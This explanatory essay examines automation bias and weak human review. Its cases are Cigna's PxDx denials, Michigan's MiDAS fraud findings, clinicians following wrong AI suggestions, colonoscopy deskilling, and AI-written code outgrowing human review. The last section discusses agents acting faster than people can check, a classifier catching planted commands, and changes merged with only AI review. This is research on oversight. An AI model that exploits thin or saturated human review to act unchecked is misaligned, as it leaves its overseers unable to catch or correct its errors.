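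The average doesn't show whether the denials were correct. If the list is medically sound, Cigna may have been entitled to refuse most of the mismatched claims, and signing those denials quickly does patients no harm. To find the error rate, independent doctors would need to check a random sample of denied claims against the patients' files. Neither ProPublica nor Cigna gives an error rate. They also don't report how many of the software's denials the medical directors refused to sign, so the catch rate is unknown.

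ProPublica describes a clearly wrong denial in which Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently looked at the records, so the problem went beyond speed. Even a reviewer who reads the file will repeat the software's error if they apply a bad rule.

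Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, or about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials. If one denial in ten was wrong, appeals could correct at most 15,000 of the 30,000 errors.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna says ProPublica's story was full of factual errors. By its account, PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, 94% of the claims it reviews are paid automatically, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims Cigna handles. The company says nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. It says doctors in its network should not bill patients for what it refuses to pay. It also says that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

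Some of these points limit the harm, especially for patients who stay in the network. But the 94% figure describes claims that no doctor had to review, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the other 6%. If the 300,000 denials were that 6%, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in two months, so even a small percentage affected many people.

Cigna also says that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, uses a similar process. ProPublica responds that Medicare's system automatically blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds. The distinction matters because rejecting a claim on medical grounds requires a doctor.

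In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software but "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". PxDx isn't AI in the usual sense, but a fixed procedure for comparing codes is, by most definitions, a very simple algorithm. Reviewers can rubber-stamp a simple list as easily as the output of a sophisticated model.

Cigna gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides filed in court. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before they approved a denial. Its account doesn't mention the patient's medical records.

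### The lawsuits and state law

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, because the patients themselves alleged that doctors used PxDx to deny claims.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm make the decision merely because a medical director "pushes the button" at the end. At that stage of a case, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the order did not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

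The patients lost on other points. Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six also lost their other claims, because a Cigna medical officer swore that their insurance claims had not gone through PxDx and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this lack of evidence as a wider problem for people who sue insurers. A patient usually sees only the denial letter, while the insurer has the records of how it reached the decision.

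The two sides in the case were still gathering evidence in August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class of patients on 29 October, and the court's schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. Patients in Connecticut are pursuing a similar case, and the two cases share witnesses and documents.

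California law already required a licensed physician, competent in the clinical issues, to make any denial based on medical necessity. The patients rely on that law in one of their surviving claims. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with its rules.

Becker's *Lawsuits pile up against Cigna over alleged mass claim denials* reports that Pennsylvania lawmakers introduced a bill to make insurers disclose how they use AI in claims review. After Drozd's ruling, NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* noted that several other states were considering bills on AI in coverage decisions. Disclosure would help patients prove how an insurer handled their claims, but it wouldn't give the insurer's doctors more time to review them. Requiring a doctor to make the decision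 would also add little where a doctor already signs the denials, unless the law specifies what the doctor must examine, as legal tests of meaningful human involvement try to do.

### How MiDAS turned mismatches into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency decided most of its fraud cases without human sign-off. Its computer system, MiDAS, ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, and decided cases going back as far as 2007.

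Many of the fraud findings came from the way the agency used wage records. Unemployment benefit depends on whether someone worked in a particular week, but the agency often had only an employer's total for the quarter, which it averaged across all the weeks. Someone who earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven, would appear to have earned $600 in every week, including the weeks spent unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages.

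Even an accurate mismatch shows at most that someone was overpaid, and they might have misunderstood a question or got a date wrong. Fraud requires intent, which a wage record doesn't show. To establish intent, somebody has to ask the claimant or look for other evidence, but in the automated cases the program made the finding from whatever information was available.

### What Michigan found when it rechecked

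The first results came out in December 2016, when Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the rechecked findings were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that the state had reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud.

The agency then extended the review to cases that had involved staff. It published the final results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The percentages for the two groups are the agency's, and the rest of the last two columns follows from them:

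| How the agency first decided the case | Cases rechecked | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The 93% figure covers only the cases rechecked by late 2016, so 85% is a better estimate for all the automated cases.

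Some claimants whose fraud findings were reversed had still done something wrong or owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Penalising them as fraudsters was still a serious error.

### Why the cases with staff involvement also went wrong

A progress report from May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains many of the errors in the second group. By then the agency had rechecked 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. It gave these reasons:

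- In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages.
- In 15%, it contacted the claimant during the recheck and learned something new.
- In 7.5%, information had arrived after the original decision and the agency had not taken it into account.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment at all.
- In the remaining 0.5%, an appeals body had sent the case back.

Averaging was the agency's own practice, so an employee who followed it carefully would confirm the software's mistake. The agency reversed roughly 4,950 cases that involved averaging and about 1,920 (20%) of the other 9,500. Most of the errors in the whole group therefore came from a rule that the staff and the software both applied, and checking individual cases more carefully against that rule would not have removed them.

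The 72% figure may slightly overstate the share of accusations that were false. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't. Some of the claimants may have worked in the weeks in question, but the agency could no longer prove it.

Many of the other errors came from missing information, which investigators probably had little time to collect. Government Technology cites a September 2014 report that found older cases were taking up 33% of the agency's workload, with the backlog expected to continue. The agency has not said how long its staff spent on each fraud case, so the effect of the backlog on these decisions is a guess.

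### Why the 85% and the 44% are hard to compare

Staff involvement may not explain why the error rate was roughly half as high in cases that involved a person, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant. People the agency managed to reach may have differed from those it didn't, and the investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence of fraud.

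The composition of the groups is also unclear. In May the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement and a little over 20,000 automated ones. By August the figures were 22,589 and 40,195, and the agency did not explain the change. The August figures exclude 4,955 cases that people had already taken through the appeals process. The agency's phrase in May, "some level of staff involvement", could cover anything from a full interview to a quick look at the screen.

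The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so the table omits flagged cases in which an investigator cleared the claimant. Investigators missed about 9,900 wrongly flagged people. If they had cleared another 10,000, they would have caught about half of the software's mistakes, and if they had cleared nobody, they would have caught none. The reversal rate would be 44% either way, so it doesn't measure how well investigators caught those mistakes.

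The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and let only trained staff make them. It later made its new practices binding in a legal settlement and, according to Michigan Advance, has since replaced MiDAS. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges still reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the cases that reached them. That figure isn't limited to fraud, and people who appeal often bring new evidence, so it is not an error rate for the new process. It does suggest that many decisions still needed correcting after staff took over.

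### Targets, staffing and the signature

The average time per case is the reviewers' total available hours divided by the number of cases they must finish. A manager who sets both numbers therefore limits how thorough the reviews can be, even if reviewers are told to be careful. A reviewer who spends longer on one file must rush the others or miss the target.

Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, by Rucker and Armstrong, reports similar pressure outside PxDx. Debby Day, a former medical director, told them her bosses cared more about speed than about being right. According to a summary by Ethical Psychology (2024), Day said that Cigna expected some reviews to take as little as four minutes and that some employees called the practice "click and close". She also said speed affected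 raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*. It also said its productivity dashboard had caused "inadvertent confusion" and that it was reassessing the dashboard's use.

Day thought four minutes was too short for the cases she handled. PxDx claims are simpler, but giving each of the 300,000 denials even four minutes would have taken 20,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 60 doctors for two months. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he considered inefficient.

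Insurers involve doctors even when nobody expects them to read the files, because the law requires a doctor's decision for a medical denial. The doctor's signature is the record of that decision, and it looks the same whether the doctor studied the file for ten minutes or signed fifty denials at once. A regulator or judge will check how the doctor reached the decision only if somebody complains, and most patients don't even appeal. Having doctors read the files therefore costs the insurer money and usually gives it no extra legal protection.

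A former official who helped design PxDx said that people at Cigna thought the system might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it. If Drozd's reading of the plans holds up at trial, a doctor's signature alone will not satisfy the plans' requirements for a denial.

The signature also attaches a person's name to the decision. ProPublica named three medical directors and printed how many claims each had denied, although other people had written the list and designed the batches. The directors fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone fairly well, except that they could have refused to sign. It is not known what would have happened to a director who refused.

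## Doctors who read images with machine suggestions

Radiologists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with AI suggestions work under much better conditions than Cigna's doctors, who signed denials in seconds, or Michigan's investigators, who applied a faulty rule. They can see the whole image, have trained for years to read it, and can overrule the software. Experiments still find that many of them follow wrong suggestions, although large trials find that doctors detect more cancers with AI than without it.

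### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms for *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper in *Radiology*. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

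The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
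| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column approximates the catch rate, but may slightly understate it because a radiologist who rejects one wrong grade can still pick another. Even so, the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, gave the wrong grade in more than half of these cases.

Experience helped most when the suggested grade overstated how suspicious the image was. In these cases, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 and very experienced ones 1.2 on the researchers' measure of how far a suggestion pulled their grades.

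This is an early result. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than doctors would meet with software in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The figure for very experienced radiologists rests on only five people. Because the table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them.

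Another simulated study did measure accuracy without AI support. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, the 223 health professionals made correct decisions far more often with correct AI support than with none, and wrong support lowered their accuracy to well below that baseline.

It is hard to guess how the mammography result would change in a real clinic. Radiologists might be more careful there for fear of harming a patient. But they have less reason to check software that is nearly always right, and Bainbridge argued that people cannot stay attentive when very little happens.

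### Cancers that the software misses

Radiologists can also make mistakes when the software marks nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the breast screening programme of the NHS, Britain's public health service. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first read the mammograms unaided, then read them six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks and scores suspicious regions.

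AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports results for 60 cases that researchers chose so that the AI tool would often be wrong. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of them. On those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detect) was 71% unaided but 39% with the tool. With the tool, they overlooked cancers they could usually find by themselves, apparently because it had not marked them.

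Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked slightly less closely at these cases when they had the tool. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These differences look too small to account for a fall of 32 percentage points. Perhaps the readers still looked at the cancer but dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

False alarms did less damage. On the 14 healthy cases where the tool marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The tool scored its marks, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something without the tool. Only two did with it, although it showed three marks with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%.

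*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* studied nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. It also suggests that experts can resist false alarms. When the software wrongly marked a bulge, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

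An expert can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot. If the software misses a cancer, the expert can find it only by searching the whole image as if the software were not there, which is the work the software was supposed to reduce.

Ten readers is a small sample, and because everyone used the tool in the second round, its effect can't be separated from the effect of seeing the cases again. But a second look at the same images should, if anything, make cancers easier to find.

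### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give doctors a different kind of suggestion, a diagnosis with written reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

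Assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

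These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects a doctor who reads it. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the drop on the three cases with wrong recommendations was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the rest presumably never saw the errors.

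Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also didn't include doctors who worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

An earlier randomised trial described by Sánchez did include such a group. Fifty doctors worked on difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual references. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors had access to better answers than their own and mostly failed to benefit from them. The researchers suggested several reasons, such as poor prompting and doctors rejecting correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but did not test any of them.

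*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 did modestly improve doctors' performance on tasks where information arrived in stages.

Human experts may mislead doctors as easily as AI does. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. So part of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary willingness to take advice when unsure.

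### Colonoscopies without AI, before and after its arrival

Doctors who rely on software may also get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

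At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

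Before they started working with machine suggestions, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of about 28 years of experience.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI during colonoscopies, as if waiting for the software to highlight something.

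### Why the comparison cannot prove deskilling

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. To do that, the researchers would have needed data from similar clinics that did not use the software during the same months, or a trial that randomly assigned doctors to use it or not.

The number of eligible colonoscopies at the clinics rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this.

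But most of the increase came from Poland suspending its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have swapped one kind of examination for another without working much harder. A change in the patients seems a more serious problem than fatigue, because patients from the waiting list might have had fewer adenomas.

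The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

The examinations with AI in the second period give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% in the first period, when they had no AI. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, so if the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been around 34%. Detection in the second period was therefore lower than expected both with and without AI. If the patients in that period had fewer adenomas, that would explain both results. Deskilling could also explain them if doctors had begun to search less carefully even with the software running, since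 it can only mark what the camera shows.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. The clinics with the highest rates beforehand saw the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to be lower when measured again, even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed.

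It is also unclear how much the patients were harmed. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate in both periods (roughly 6 per 100 examinations), but they found too few to rule out a sizeable change.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the study's own title, accept that behaviour changed but call it "skill reallocation". On their view, doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what a growth is. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let unaided detection decay, and they recommend regular practice with the software off. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and said that it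 was not designed to give definitive conclusions.

### What happened when clinics removed the software

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

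| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69, which lies outside that interval. But the two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian one leaves out many small growths, which are mostly what this kind of software helps doctors find.

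The Norwegian result is also limited by its before-and-after design. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came well over a year after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of these doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the software, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the Polish doctors had got into the habit of waiting for marks on the screen, that habit could fade once the software was gone for good. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested a change of habit instead. On this reading, "deskilling" is the wrong word for what happened in Poland, though the patients examined on days without AI would still have been worse off.

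### Trials where doctors did better with AI

The best evidence for combining doctors and software comes from MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and that the reading workload fell by 44%.

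The MASAI trial counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, because finding more cancers at screening would mean less if radiologists were also missing dangerous ones. There were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so AI-supported reading was at least not clearly worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

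Randomised trials have also found a benefit from AI in colonoscopy. In one trial of 685 patients, the adenoma detection rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials with an average gain of 8.1 percentage points. They suggest that using AI on other patients could have made doctors in the comparison groups worse at working unaided, which would exaggerate the gain. Studies of everyday practice have often found no benefit.

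MASAI doesn't contradict the experiments with planted errors. Radiologists could do badly on the few mammograms that the software gets wrong and still do better overall. Suppose the software misses a share *m* of cancers. On those, radiologists' sensitivity falls by *L* percentage points, and on the cancers that the software marks it rises by *G*. They find more cancers overall if

(1 − *m*)*G* > *mL*.

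Given the 32-point fall that Taib and colleagues measured, software that misses 10% of cancers must add more than about 3.6 points on the rest to be worth having. In their test set, the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%), so it would have had to add more than 17 points. The same readers could therefore do better with AI in a screening clinic even if they do worse with it in a laboratory test where the software makes many errors. But the women whose cancers the software misses may be worse off than without it, even if the clinic's average improves.

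### Reading first, and learning about errors

A common proposal is for doctors to form their own opinion before they see the software's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues that tested whether the order matters. Radiologists followed a wrong AI recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they gave their own reading first, they abandoned a correct answer for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

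Reading first made almost no difference here, which is disappointing for such a popular safeguard. The 33.9% figure may even make it look more effective than it was. Radiologists could abandon a correct answer only if their first reading was correct, so if the 180 cases include some where it was wrong, the rate among correct first readings was higher than 33.9%.

An independent reading may still have other advantages. It makes the doctor search the whole image, which protects against cancers the software fails to mark, whereas Pesapane's comparison concerned wrong recommendations. It also leaves a record of the doctor's initial judgment, so a hospital can see how often the software leads doctors to change a right answer to a wrong one.

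RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that 12 radiologists in a Dutch experiment read 150 mammograms more accurately with AI support and took no longer. According to the trade summary *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, they tended to look over more of the breast before turning on the AI's marks, then concentrated on the marked regions. They seem to have searched first without being required to. The experiment did not test whether this habit improved their accuracy.

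In Pesapane's experiment, showing doctors why the software made a suggestion had a larger effect than the order did. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software, roughly halved both kinds of error. Among junior readers, the rate of following a wrong recommendation fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. AuntMinnieEurope reports that even with heatmaps, wrong recommendations led to a biased decision in about one case in five. Dratsch's experiment also used a heatmap, and most radiologists followed the wrong suggestions anyway.

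Doctors also need to know when to doubt the software. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases. Three of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so either could be responsible. The traffic light would also fail on an error that all three models shared.

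In ordinary practice, doctors often get no such warning and may never learn that a suggestion was wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how well the software performs across all patients. A hospital can measure this by comparing alerts with what later happened to its patients, and can then tell its doctors which kinds of case the software gets wrong.

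## Code and agent runs produced faster than people can check them

In software development, AI produces the work that people have to check, so the work can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. Radiology is different because AI doesn't increase the number of patients, and a radiologist who uses it still reads one patient's mammogram at a time.

Before a developer merges a pull request (a proposed code change) into the product, a colleague usually reads it and comments on or approves it. Many software teams rely on this checkpoint to catch mistakes the author missed.

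### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. The unnamed company shared records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no part in the analysis.

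The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Reviewers had to deal with all of the extra code, but AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers who took up AI with coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold rise, and some other methods gave lower estimates.

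Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. If the medians are a fair guide, each reviewer faced about three and a half times as many lines of code.

### How review changed

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that a person approved without commenting stayed at about half.

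These percentages don't show how much the number of pull requests grew. The table below applies them to a period in early 2025 with 100 pull requests and an equally long period in April 2026 with 310. This assumes the paper's starting percentages hold for early 2025. The 2026 figures are approximate.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
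| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at the company were reviewing more code than before, but about nine times as many changes now went in with no human review.

Limited time explains most of the fall in comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. If each reviewer can comment on only a fixed number, then with 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many pull requests, the share receiving comments should fall from 39% to about 19% (39% × 1.5 ÷ 3.1). It fell to 21%. Reviewers may also have come to trust AI's code too much, but that isn't needed to explain these figures.

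Automated AI review took over much of the checking, rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. Since 32% had no human review and only 16% had no automated review, at least 16% of all pull requests must have had only automated review. Late in the study, the company deliberately removed the human checkpoint for some pull requests by sending them through AI review and automatic approval.

People don't seem to have rushed their reviews of AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments. They were about as likely as other pull requests to get a human review. Review became thinner for all code, including the small share that people still wrote themselves.

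A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Reviewers already approved half of the company's pull requests without comment before the mandate. As with permission prompts for single commands, we would need to know what share of the problems reviewers catch to tell whether they are really checking, and the study doesn't measure that.

Human review is less common for AI-written code in open-source projects too, though the pattern is less simple. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public AI repositories of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that share held steady over the period. The share for AI-written pull requests was lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor,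 so a few very productive contributors probably cause it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the share with human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Even in early 2024, before they used AI agents, these contributors were getting less review than others.

Teams might also adopt automated review first and then let volume grow because they have it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that volume and AI review were correlated among developers, but could not establish from this which came first. Its interviews suggest that rising volume comes first. Between 13% and 23% of the developers surveyed used AI to write review comments without a person involved.

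### What the revert rate would miss

Teams revert, or undo, a merged change usually because something broke. Reverts didn't become a larger share of the company's pull requests as human review declined. This is good evidence against a sudden flood of changes that immediately broke the product, and it counts in favour of the company's approach.

The merge rate is less informative. He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more code, or developers may have abandoned more drafts that had taken little effort. Like an approval rate, the merge rate doesn't measure how many bad changes got through.

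Counting reverts also misses defects that developers repair with another change. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers made 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But this comparison leaves out fixes made by colleagues and defects found months later.

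A revert also depends on somebody noticing the problem, which is less likely when fewer people read the code. If developers used to notice half of all bad changes and now notice a third, an unchanged revert rate would mean that bad changes had risen by 50%. Some harms, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, may not lead to a revert. Developers also learn about each other's work partly by reviewing it, and the revert rate doesn't measure whether the team still understands its own code.

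The paper reports that after the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. A revert is a pull request that undoes earlier work, so the figure doesn't show that developers undid AI-written code less often.

Quality may still have held up because automated review catches as much as the human review it replaced. Anthropic's classifier did much better than people at spotting planted commands, and the same might be true of automated code review. The company in the study could test this by planting known defects in pull requests. The study covers only that company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its spending on it, so others may see less growth and less strain.

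### Oversight saturation

Attentive reviewers with good information can still fail because there is too much to read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of multi-agent systems. Oversight saturates when agents take more actions than the people responsible for them can examine in time to step in.

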